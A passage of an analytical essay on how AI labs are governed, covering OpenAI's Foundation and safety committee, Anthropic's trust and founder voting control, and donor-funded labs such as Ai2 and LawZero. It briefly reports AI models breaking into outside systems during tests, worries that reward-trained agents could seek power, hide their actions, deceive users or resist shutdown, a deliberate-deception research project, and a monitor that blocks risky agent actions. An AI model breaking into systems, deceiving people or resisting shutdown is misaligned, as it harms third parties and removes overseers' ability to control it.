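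It is much less clear that the Foundation's control caused the pauses. The SSC may have demanded them, approved them or only heard about them afterwards. OpenAI's managers had other reasons to stop, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new regulation shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public. Anthropic, which no charity controls, also paused some of its training that summer.

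In its essay, OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and proposed shared limits so that cautious labs would not fall behind. Non-profit hospitals with for-profit neighbours face similar competitive pressure. A charity's board can stop only its own company, which may lose customers to a less careful lab with each month of delay.

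The restraint was also temporary. By December OpenAI was offering its Astra models to more developers, including users of Grok Build, a programming tool owned by Musk's SpaceX. In August OpenAI had planned to cut the tool off because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, but it dropped the plan after agreeing on stronger protections, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

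### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so the Foundation's power to appoint and remove company directors is largely a power over its own directors. These nine owe their loyalty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, but in most company decisions they have to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. The agreements require them to attend annual training on the difference, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

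Many of the directors also have business ties to OpenAI. In early September, Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten with commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company Quora is a large customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, and that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras.

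These ties don't prove that any director made a bad decision, and experienced technology executives are likely to have some. In OpenAI's defense, Altman is the only director who is an employee or manager, and the agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent. But the board itself decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. The research on Danish companies gives some reason to doubt this arrangement. It found better financial results where foundation leaders kept their distance from managers, although it did not study safety.

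The SSC also seems to lack staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and they work mainly on grants. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba moved from the company to lead the Foundation's work on AI resilience. The Foundation was also looking for a director in March, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), and still had no chief executive in September.

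Taylor's testimony in Musk's lawsuit amounts to OpenAI's reply. He described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company "does AI research and ensures safety". It makes sense to put safety researchers where the models are. But a committee that depends on the company for its information can catch only the problems that managers recognise and report, and the Hugging Face incident shows that managers can miss serious ones.

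The lack of staff would be easy to fix. The company has to lend the Foundation any people, models and other resources it reasonably needs for free, and the Foundation's board settles disagreements about what it needs. The Foundation could also pay for its own experts. A team of 50 at an assumed $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, or 5% of the grants the Foundation has pledged. If the committee still has no staff, that is probably because the directors don't think it needs any or haven't asked.

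In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work inside the company to evaluate its models and safeguards, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations resemble the independent certifiers that Glaeser and Shleifer described in the diamond trade. They might give the SSC better information, but the committee keeps the power to halt a release.

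*OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of dissolving four safety teams over about two years, the last shortly before the Hugging Face incident. A company can close a team and move the team's work elsewhere, so this is weaker evidence than figures for staff or computing power would be.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. The agreements gave the Foundation a year from the restructuring to have two directors who were not on the company's board. Kolter was the first, and Christiano became the second about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls his appointment the bare minimum and suspects that OpenAI wanted good publicity after the Hugging Face incident. That may be true, but a director chosen partly for publicity can still be hard to ignore, especially one who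 has publicly called the industry's safety efforts inadequate.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He called these subjective estimates that he could not derive from a precise model. He mainly worries that AI systems could soon do AI research without people, and that each improvement would speed up the next. He also fears that labs' practice of training AI agents to earn as much reward as possible could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is not just theoretical.

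He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every lab by results they can verify. He was encouraged that other members of the SSC and OpenAI's leaders took the problem seriously. He thought that labs could do a lot on their own, including slowing down, but that countries would have to coordinate to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

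His figures show how far the Foundation's financial interest could differ from its mission. In a hypothetical case, a delay would remove a 4% risk of catastrophe but reduce OpenAI's value by 10%, which would lower the value of the Foundation's $167 billion stake by $16.7 billion. (No delay by a single lab could realistically remove that much risk.) A 4% chance of losing the whole stake is an expected loss of only $6.7 billion, so an owner who cared only about money would reject the delay, while a director who considered everyone who might die in the catastrophe would choose it.

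Christiano has one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board. He will probably have more influence on the much smaller SSC, where his expertise could help the committee decide what to ask for. He could also resign publicly if the company ignored the committee, which would embarrass OpenAI more than a private disagreement.

### Who can enforce the purpose

Members of the public cannot ordinarily sue to make the charity follow its purpose, and the shareholders who can sue the company mostly bought their shares to make money. The Foundation is also a large shareholder and could sue, but nine of its directors would be deciding whether to sue a board they sit on.

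Musk, a donor to OpenAI, sued it for $150 billion, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises or whether a charity may turn itself into the controlling shareholder of a for-profit company, and a successful appeal about the deadline wouldn't either.

The remaining check is the attorneys general, who can take the Foundation's directors to court for neglecting the mission, for instance if the directors fail, for commercial reasons, to halt a dangerous release. The restructuring gave the attorneys general less to supervise, because the charity no longer manages the whole business, but it gave them specific promises to enforce and regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders. California can bring disputes over its agreement with OpenAI to a court in San Francisco, and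 OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

California gets 21 days' notice of a change in control, which gives it time to object but no veto, and three weeks is short for examining a trillion-dollar company. The state also has an economic interest in OpenAI. In the first commitment of their agreement, OpenAI promises to keep its headquarters in California, and the agreement's introduction mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. An attorney general who threatened to block a major release would have to consider whether OpenAI might reduce its business in the state.

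California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The investigation could be the first real test of the agreements if it examines what the directors and the SSC knew, as well as whether the company broke the state's AI safety law. The Federal Trade Commission has also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but it enforces consumer protection law and has no duty to protect a charity's mission.

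The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had not published the first one by early September 2026, but the anniversary of the restructuring was still several weeks away. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover each time the SSC delayed a model, the committee's staff, and whether its powers will survive the public offering OpenAI now plans for 2027.

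The coalition also asked the attorneys general to require that the SSC's reasons for important decisions be written down at the time. Directors who approve a model for commercial reasons can say afterwards that they thought humanity would benefit. Without records of what they knew and discussed, an attorney general would find it very hard to prove otherwise.

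## Anthropic and the trust that elects most of its board

Anthropic may pay profit to its shareholders without limit, but trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of its directors. At OpenAI, the controlling charity also owns about a quarter of the business, so it gains when the business does well. Anthropic therefore comes closer to showing how disinterested control affects a company that has no ban on paying out profit.

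### Why the founders wanted shareholders

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, and Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME. They set up Anthropic in 2021 because they believed a lab could make AI safer only by building leading models itself. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who designed its trust, made the stronger claim in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales.

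Some safety research needs a capable model. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project in which the researcher Evan Hubinger planned to train a version of Claude to deceive its users, then check whether standard training methods removed the deception. A weak model would probably have failed to deceive anyone.

Donations were unlikely to pay for such models. OpenAI's charity received about $130 million in total donations, while Anthropic raised $7 billion in roughly the year to May 2024, mostly from Amazon and Google. Those companies wanted shares, which a charity cannot sell.

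Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) allows Anthropic's directors to weigh other things against profit, but its general counsel, Brian Israel, described this to TIME as "a flexibility, not a mandate". Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders wanted something more because the general public, unlike customers, staff and suppliers, can't bargain with a company over what it does to them, and only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic therefore created a stockholder whose job is to consider the public. It wrote an early version of this arrangement into its investment documents in 2021, two years before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

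### The trustees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has five trustees, who own no equity in Anthropic. Their power over the board comes from a single Class T share, which they cannot sell. Anthropic's board chose the first five. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

Paul Christiano, an original trustee who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left the trust in 2024 for a government job. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026, alongside Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. None of these four became known for AI research. Weiss's warning about stewards who mean well but know less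 than the founders applies to them, although Bernanke has more experience than most founders of judging rare disasters.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need, and they get advance notice of some major changes to the business. Anthropic may refuse a request to protect customers' secrets or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. OpenAI's former directors, two of whom learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, might have welcomed a similar right to request information, although it helps only trustees who know what to ask for.

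### Who fills the seven seats

Press accounts of Anthropic's 2026 prospectus differ on how many of the board's seven seats the trust fills. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which describes a September draft, says four. The Tech Portal, writing after the listing, also says four. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, says the trust fills three seats by itself and needs someone else's consent to fill a fourth.

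| Seats | Who chooses the director | Who else has to agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | The trust | Nobody |
| Three, including Dario and Daniela Amodei | Stockholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders | Nobody |
| One | The trust nominates | The board's nominating committee |

These accounts are compatible if the seventh seat counts as one of the trust's. The prospectus, as quoted by Boston 25 News, says the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the directors who make up a majority, and "generally" allows for an exception. Anthropic also calls itself a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because the trust elects most of the board, which means at least four of the seven seats.

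Controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder and Dario's sister, on the committee. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust elects most of its board, but the trust needs the committee's consent to fill the remaining seats in that majority.

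Boston 25 News expects the founders to control the committee. If they do, the trustees could replace three directors at once in a serious dispute, but not the seventh. The founders couldn't put their own candidate in the seventh seat either, because the trust makes the nomination, so whoever already held the seat would stay and could cast the deciding vote. This gives the trust less power than the plan TIME described in 2024, under which it would elect a majority of the board, three of five directors.

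The founders decide most other votes through their company, Founder LLC, which holds the share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share. Outside investors therefore cannot fill any board seat against the founders' wishes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the prospectus's warning that this structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover harder. The structure protects Anthropic from the bidder in Hart and Zingales's example, who offers shareholders a premium and then makes the company more harmful.

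Unlike the trustees, the founders have a great deal of money at stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. Financial Express lists the seven founders' holdings from the prospectus, which total about 1.7 billion shares, including options and similar awards. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. They have pledged 80% of it to charitable causes, which would leave each about $4 billion.

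A founder who sells too many shares can be removed from Founder LLC. This rule is presumably meant to keep control with people committed to the company, but it also ties the founders' control to their financial stake, even though Anthropic separates control from profit for its trustees.

The founders' special share starts to expire once two or fewer founders or successors remain. The board would then split into three groups elected in different years, so a hostile shareholder would need at least two elections to win a majority.

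### What the trust cannot do

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023, for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no direct power to do so in the prospectus either. The trustees would need the support of four of the seven directors. If the Amodeis and the third director elected by stockholders opposed the dismissal, all four of the others would have to vote for it.

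Investors probably like that the trust has to work through directors. In the week of Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking Israel whether the same thing could happen at the company, and he told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could. Working through directors makes the trust less likely to throw the company into sudden chaos, but it also makes the trust slow to act in an emergency.

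The trust also cannot veto a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a contract that lets it halt one, while Anthropic's trustees can only advise the directors beforehand or replace some of them afterwards. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by Boston 25 News, similarly says that the trust cannot direct everyday management. Anthropic never intended it to. The company expected the trustees to focus on extreme events, for example by making sure that managers had reasons to test for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. But the release of a dangerous model may look like ordinary business until something goes wrong.

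If the trustees neglect their purpose, only Anthropic and stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can take them to court. Members of the public cannot sue, although the founders created the trust for their benefit.

### Changing the trust

Morley and colleagues set out the rules for changing the trust as they stood in 2023. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, they could instead agree a change with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the supermajority required would grow over time. Anthropic did not give the percentages when it announced the trust. It explained that the structure was an experiment and that few people get something like this right at the first attempt.

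In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call this provision a "kill switch" for investors. They think the history of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream company, explains why investors would want one. Its independent directors tried to stop sales in Israeli-controlled territories, and boycotts followed in July 2021. According to Fortune (2026), the market value of its parent company, Unilever, fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave its Israeli licensee the right to sell there permanently.

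Unilever sold hundreds of other products, so a dispute over ice cream probably did not cause the whole fall. The second half of the story is more relevant to Anthropic, because the guardians had authority over the brand's social mission but the owner could sign a contract that nullified their decision.

The investors' override reassures Fried and Reiter, who want to protect investors from the guardians, but *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that it could defeat the trust's purpose. The trust exists to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and the override lets those people remove its powers.

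The founders' new voting power may have changed who can use the override. If their 50.1% counts towards the supermajority, outside investors cannot reach one without them. With a two-thirds threshold, for example, the founders would need another 16.6 percentage points, about a third of the remaining votes, and their own ordinary shares would supply some of those. The trust would then be well protected against investors acting alone, but much less so against the founders. If the founders' 50.1% does not count, the investors for whom Anthropic designed the override still control it.

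The prospectus also allows for the trust's share to disappear or pass to someone who isn't bound by the mission. The stated aim, which KSL quotes, is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would still have to follow the public benefit rules, but those rules let them decide how much weight to give the public benefit.

### The bills after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most on record, and a group of technology companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. With the private sale and the roughly $79.4 billion that Anthropic itself received from the public offering, the total is about $237 billion, before any spending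 since September.

The company has committed to spending nearly four times as much, about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, almost all for computing power and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would need about thirteen years' revenue to cover its commitments, even if it had no other costs. It has to grow very quickly, raise more money or renegotiate.

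Anthropic can afford a short delay. If holding back a model for three months cost a fifth of a quarter's revenue, the company would lose about $3.4 billion, less than 2% of its cash. Amodei said at the listing that the money put the company in a stronger position to do the right thing, and for a delay of that length he seems to be correct. A two-year halt while rivals continued would be much harder to afford, because Anthropic would still have to pay for data centres as customers left. In the extended version of Glaeser and Shleifer's model, Anthropic is a lab with a very large K, the surplus it must earn for its next models, and this limits what even public-spirited directors can afford.

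The listing also gave Anthropic's staff a daily price for their shares. Most existing holders cannot sell for up to 180 days, and the founders and other large holders cannot sell for up to a year. But about 3.6 billion shares, worth around $300 billion at the offer price, can be sold sooner, and employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. A costly safety decision in the next few months would therefore reduce employees' wealth while most of it was still locked up. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in November 2023, awaiting a share sale that Altman's dismissal had put in doubt. Anthropic's employees may care less about the share price once they have sold, but they will also find it easier to leave.

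Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Anthropic gives its strategic partners shares without ordinary votes, so they cannot outvote the trust. But *Amoral Drift*'s warning about superstakeholders does not depend on votes. Microsoft had no votes at OpenAI in 2023, yet its offer to hire the staff was enough to give it influence over the company.

### The pledge to pause

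The clearest test of Anthropic's willingness to pause development came before the listing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, had included a pledge to pause if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

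A serious argument for the change is that if a careful lab stops while it is level with a careless one, the careless lab takes the lead and the world may be no safer. But the new policy no longer requires a pause when the race is close, which is when labs are most tempted to cut corners. The trust was more than two years old by then and did not prevent the change, though its trustees may have agreed with it.

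Anthropic did stop some work that summer. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, some of which dated back to April. In a post on 31 August it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused for several weeks its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards. These pauses show that Anthropic will interrupt training without a formal pledge, but they came after the break-ins and covered only the riskier part of its training.

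Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that companies coordinate on the pace of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. That proposal is the easiest of the three for a single company to adopt, because it doesn't require Anthropic to slow down. The commitment had some effect on OpenAI. Altman promised to match it, and the company let evaluators in that November.

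Amodei went further on the day of the listing, when he promised that Anthropic would take as long as safety required, according to the Hindustan Times. Unlike the February policy, his promise made no exception for a close competitor. If a rival catches up and Anthropic's tests are worrying, the company will have to decide whether to follow the policy or the promise. The promise doesn't define how safe is safe enough, and it is hard to see who could enforce it.

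### Releases, products and disclosure

Anthropic has sometimes released a model slowly. In 2026 it restricted Mythos Preview, which was especially good at finding and exploiting security flaws, to a limited group of users. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, and Israel had told TIME that having the best model on the market for longer brings "a very clear economic advantage". Fear of blame may also have led Anthropic to restrict the model, since a major attack carried out with Claude would have been a commercial disaster for a company about to sell shares.

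*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the accusation that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models and not push AI's capabilities forward. Anthropic later described Claude 3 Opus and its successors as advances at the frontier, without clearly admitting to a change of policy. Impressions given in private conversations are hard to verify. But the founders' stated theory, that safety research needs leading models and leading models need sales, would push a company toward building frontier models whoever owned it.

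The prospectus says Anthropic chose not to develop "commercially attractive" image and video models so that it could direct its computing power towards "research and safety priorities". This is better evidence than a promise, because competitors do sell such models. It would be stronger if Anthropic said how much of the computing power it saved went to safety, since "research" also covers making Claude more capable. The decision may also have been good business. In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei argues that companies want models they can understand and control, and a firm that sells mainly to other companies may lose little by staying out of the video market.

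Anthropic sells access to Claude and keeps the weights secret, as OpenAI does with its leading models. The listing has made Anthropic's finances much easier to inspect. Gadinis thinks investors' questions could be as powerful as anything in the company's structure. Those questions will reveal whatever affects the share price, such as a large lawsuit, but perhaps not a worrying test result on an unreleased model.

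### Has the trust changed a decision?

Nobody has publicly identified a release, training run or contract that the trust changed. Its known actions are appointments. In May 2024 it elected its first director, Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent. The board now has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic says Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has experience in an industry where regulators can delay a company's products.

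The trust could still have influence that outsiders can't see. Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and managers on AI's risks, and a private warning might delay a model without any public trace. Directors elected by the trustees might also avoid decisions they expect the trustees to dislike.

But Anthropic's behaviour so far can be explained by its founders' views, without the trust. They left OpenAI to start a lab that would put safety first, they run the company, and they hold most of the votes on general matters. The limits on Mythos Preview and the summer pauses are what one would expect from founders with those views. So is the February policy, if they believed that stopping while others continued would do no good. The trust's effect would become visible only if its trustees and the founders disagreed, and no such disagreement has become public.

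Critics also doubt that the trustees would know when to disagree. The trust shares the company's broad purpose of balancing profit against the public benefit. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by Boston 25 News, warns that people inside the Silicon Valley "bubble" really think their work is good for humanity and may not ask how to measure that. A trustee who thought the founders had the balance wrong would have no agreed measure to cite, and the founders could reply that a faster release would bring cures sooner.

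Anthropic argues that the conflict seldom arises. Its 2023 account of the trust said that commercial success pays for the frontier models its safety researchers need, and keeps the company important enough to start a "race to the top", in which other labs copy its safer practices. OpenAI's promise to match the embedded evaluators is some evidence for this, and the same essay from a small charity would probably have had less effect on Altman.

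This argument's weakness is that it supports nearly every release. More sales always pay for more research and bring more influence, so a lab that accepts the argument has no natural point at which to stop. One complaint in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion is that Anthropic has never said clearly how it would decide to stop developing larger models. A published test that stated which results would lead to a halt, whatever competitors were doing, would give the trustees something definite to enforce. The February policy moved in the opposite direction by making a pause depend on Anthropic's lead.

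## AI labs without shareholders

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), EleutherAI, Kyutai and LawZero are AI labs with no shareholders. All four are funded mainly by gifts and grants, as OpenAI was before 2019, so they are closer to donor-funded charities than to reinvestment-only companies. They can show what a lab does without owners or many customers, but not how a lab with customers and no owners would behave.

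| Lab | Legal form | Main funders | Money | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ai2, Seattle, 2014 | US 501(c)(3) charity | Paul Allen's fortune; the US government and Nvidia | Spent $145 million in 2024 | Open language models, AI for science |
| EleutherAI, online from 2020 | US 501(c)(3) charity since 2023 | Technology companies and grants | Revenue of about $2.8 million a year | Open data, study of how models learn |
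| Kyutai, Paris, 2023 | French non-profit | Three wealthy donors | Nearly €300 million promised at its launch | Open voice models |
| LawZero, Montreal, 2025 | Canadian non-profit | Philanthropists; Canada and Germany | Over US$35 million by August 2025, then up to C$300 million | AI that predicts but does not act |

### Ai2 and its main donor

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2, which has about 200 staff and is best known for its Olmo language models. Many labs publish a model's weights, but Ai2 also publishes the training data, the code and copies of the model saved part-way through training, so researchers can retrain the model with one thing changed and see the effect.

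According to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, Ai2's spending rose from $43.6 million in 2021 to $145.4 million in 2024, and contributions supplied at least 99% of its revenue every year. Starting with its 2023 return, it filed as a private foundation, which usually means a few donors supply most of the money. Its net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered less than seven months of spending.

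In March 2026 Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Microsoft then hired him along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two leading researchers, one of whom had helped lead the work on Olmo. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* cites unnamed sources who gave a change in Ai2's funding as one reason for the moves. Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions. The Fund was replacing its annual grant with a process in which Ai2 proposes projects, and the sources expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the Fund replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the Fund was still developing its strategy.

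Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to ask whether trying to keep up with technology companies was a good use of philanthropic money. Ai2 already had the money for all its 2026 programmes, so an immediate shortage does not explain why Farhadi and others left. Nor does low pay, at least by ordinary standards, since Farhadi earned $2.1 million in 2024. But Ai2 could not offer nearly as much computing power as Microsoft.

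Other backers have kept the open models going. The US government's National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia are putting $152 million over five years into a project led by Ai2 to build open models for science. That averages about $30 million a year, a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024. GeekWire reported that the project's new computing cluster near Austin, Texas, was running by early May.

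Ai2's recent work reflects both sets of wishes. In October 2026 it released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large language models. But six of the nine items on its news page from August to November concern science, the environment or robots, including a climate project with funding from Google's charitable arm. News items are only a rough guide to how Ai2 spends its money, and it worked on such subjects before the Fund existed.

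Smaller donors can specify the work in more detail. The Gates Foundation's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records a grant of $1.76 million for a test of AI systems that teach mathematics in schools. A company's customers also influence its research, but they rarely specify individual studies. A lab with many such grants may have little freedom to choose its own subjects, even though it has no shareholders.

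### EleutherAI was open before it was a charity

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group on the chat service Discord. Its founders wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3. In early 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3 and which EleutherAI says was for a time the largest open-source language model. Members of the group wrote in *EleutherAI* (2022) that they did all their research in public so that anyone could watch or join in at any stage.

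EleutherAI did not become a non-profit until early 2023, so its legal form cannot explain why it was open before then. The NonProfit Times reports that the change allowed the group to take money from Hugging Face and Stability AI, two for-profit companies whose businesses depended on open models.

EleutherAI has stayed small. Holdings' directory entry *Eleutherai Institute* lists revenue of $2.8 million but gives no year. Twenty scientists could work there full-time in 2023, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. Its director, Stella Biderman, told the US Senate that EleutherAI shared a major grant of time on the government's largest supercomputer, and asked for more public funding.

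EleutherAI has stopped trying to build the largest open models. Its Pythia models, from 2023, let researchers follow how a model changes during training, and its Common Pile is a collection of openly licensed text that others can train on. The group says it changed direction because the public had gained access to other large models, though cost would also have been a reason.

Founders' intentions and the lack of model sales explain the two labs' openness better than their legal form does. Ai2's interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said on Ai2's blog in May 2026 that working in the open was part of Allen's vision from the start. Neither lab sells access to its models, so neither loses much revenue by giving them away. OpenAI's founders, by contrast, planned for more secrecy while OpenAI was still a charity. The legal form may still help openness last, because no owner can profit by closing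 the models later.

### Companies that grew out of the labs

A charity's researchers can still get shares by leaving to start a company, as Farhadi did before he led Ai2. He co-founded Xnor.ai, which grew out of Ai2's research, and Apple bought it in 2020 for an estimated $200 million. Two of EleutherAI's founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, helped start Conjecture, a for-profit AI safety company, in 2022. Black had led EleutherAI's work on larger models, but he then had less time for it, and pursuing larger models was no longer a priority for him or Leahy.

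Kyutai is a more recent example, backed in 2023 by the French billionaires Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. It works mainly on speech and published the weights and code of Moshi, a model that can listen and talk at the same time. In late 2025 several of its researchers launched Gradium, which sells voice AI to businesses. Gradium raised $70 million from investors who included some of Kyutai's founding donors.

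The non-distribution constraint covers only Kyutai's own surplus, so a donor can still invest in a company that uses skills and ideas developed at the charity. If Gradium succeeds, people who could never earn a return from Kyutai will earn one indirectly. That need not harm Kyutai, whose published models stay public. But researchers who hope to start a company may be drawn to problems with a market, and a lab's ban on paying out profit does not prevent this.

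### LawZero and an AI without goals

LawZero is the best test of whether a charity will pursue a safety design that companies neglect. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched it in June 2025 with 15 staff. *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) lists Schmidt Sciences, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among its first donors.

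Developers train today's leading models to imitate human writing, then reward them for answers that people approve of. LawZero argues that both steps can give a model goals that nobody intended. Such a model might flatter its users or, more seriously, deceive them or resist being shut down. LawZero wants to build a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely things are and has no goals of its own.

A summary on Yoshua Bengio's website describes a system trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would hold after seeing all the evidence. It considers many possible explanations of the data, gives more weight to those that explain it well, and averages their predictions. With two explanations, A and B, the probability of an event X is

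P(X) = P(A) × P(X if A) + P(B) × P(X if B)

Suppose someone writes on a website that a pill cures colds. Either the pill works and the author is honest (explanation A), or it doesn't work and the author is selling it (explanation B). Suppose also that other evidence makes A 10% likely and B 90% likely, and that a new trial would find a benefit 80% of the time under A and 5% of the time under B. The system should then predict a benefit with a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 12.5%. A model that imitated the website would repeat the claim that the pill works. LawZero's training method therefore labels the text as something a person claimed, and the system has to infer whether the claim is true and why the person made it.

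The other important rule is that training never rewards the system for what happens after it gives an answer. A model rewarded whenever its forecast of a bank failure comes true could get more reward by publishing an alarming forecast that causes a run on the bank. LawZero rewards only how well an explanation fits the data, so training doesn't reward the system for starting a panic.

Companies could use such a predictor to check AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) explains that the predictor would estimate the chance that an agent's next action is harmful and block the action if that chance exceeds a set limit. Choosing the limit is hard. If the limit is 1%, an action with a 0.1% chance of causing harm goes through. If the risks are independent, an agent that takes 1,000 such actions has a 63% chance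 of causing harm at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). So a useful guardrail would also have to judge long sequences of actions.

LawZero's main result so far is a mathematical argument, published in July 2026, that its method is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system under stated conditions. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, and nothing in the training pushes the system to do that. The argument depends on its conditions, and a real neural network only approximates the ideal reasoner. The errors could matter most on unfamiliar questions, where people would most want a reliable warning. In September LawZero still described Scientist AI as under development, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works at a large scale.

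Companies have a reason to neglect Scientist AI, since customers pay for agents that do things. But investors also fund unusual research. The AI scientist Yann LeCun raised $1.03 billion for a company that was less than three months old and promised a different kind of AI from ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). His investors expect the design to make money if it works. Scientist AI is a better candidate for charity because it would protect many people who are not its customers, although a company could probably sell it as a guardrail if other firms wanted one.

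### LawZero's new government money

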